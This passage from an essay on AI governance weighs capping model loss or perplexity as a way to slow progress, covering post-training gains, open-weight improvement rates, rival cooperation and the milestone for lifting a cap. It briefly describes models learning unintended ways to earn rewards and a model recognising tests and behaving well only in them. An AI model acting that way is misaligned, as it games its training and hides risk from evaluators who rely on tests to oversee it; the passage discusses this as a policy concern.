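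Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, illustrate the first objection. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that they have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from training after the first stage. Kaplan warned that relying more on that later training might be the more dangerous path. A model that developers reward for results can learn to get them in ways nobody intended, so a limit on loss could slow the safer kind of progress and speed up the riskier kind.

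Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, a year under a fixed limit would produce about six months of ordinary progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into other ways of improving models. Halving the pace would still help a legislature that needs a year for each revision a good deal.

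The limits also work only if rivals keep to them. Gruetzemacher points out that not everyone gains from cooperating on AI. A company that ignored the limit while others obeyed it would take the lead. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even if they wanted to cooperate. A published limit would at least give companies a definite line to watch, although nobody knows how far it is from the real danger.

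The milestone that lets companies go past a limit may be the hardest part to get right. Companies would have to show that they could understand and monitor their models, but METR was not confident that the methods Anthropic used in 2026 would detect a higher risk. If a model recognised the tests and behaved well in them, its developer could reach the milestone in good faith and raise the limit.
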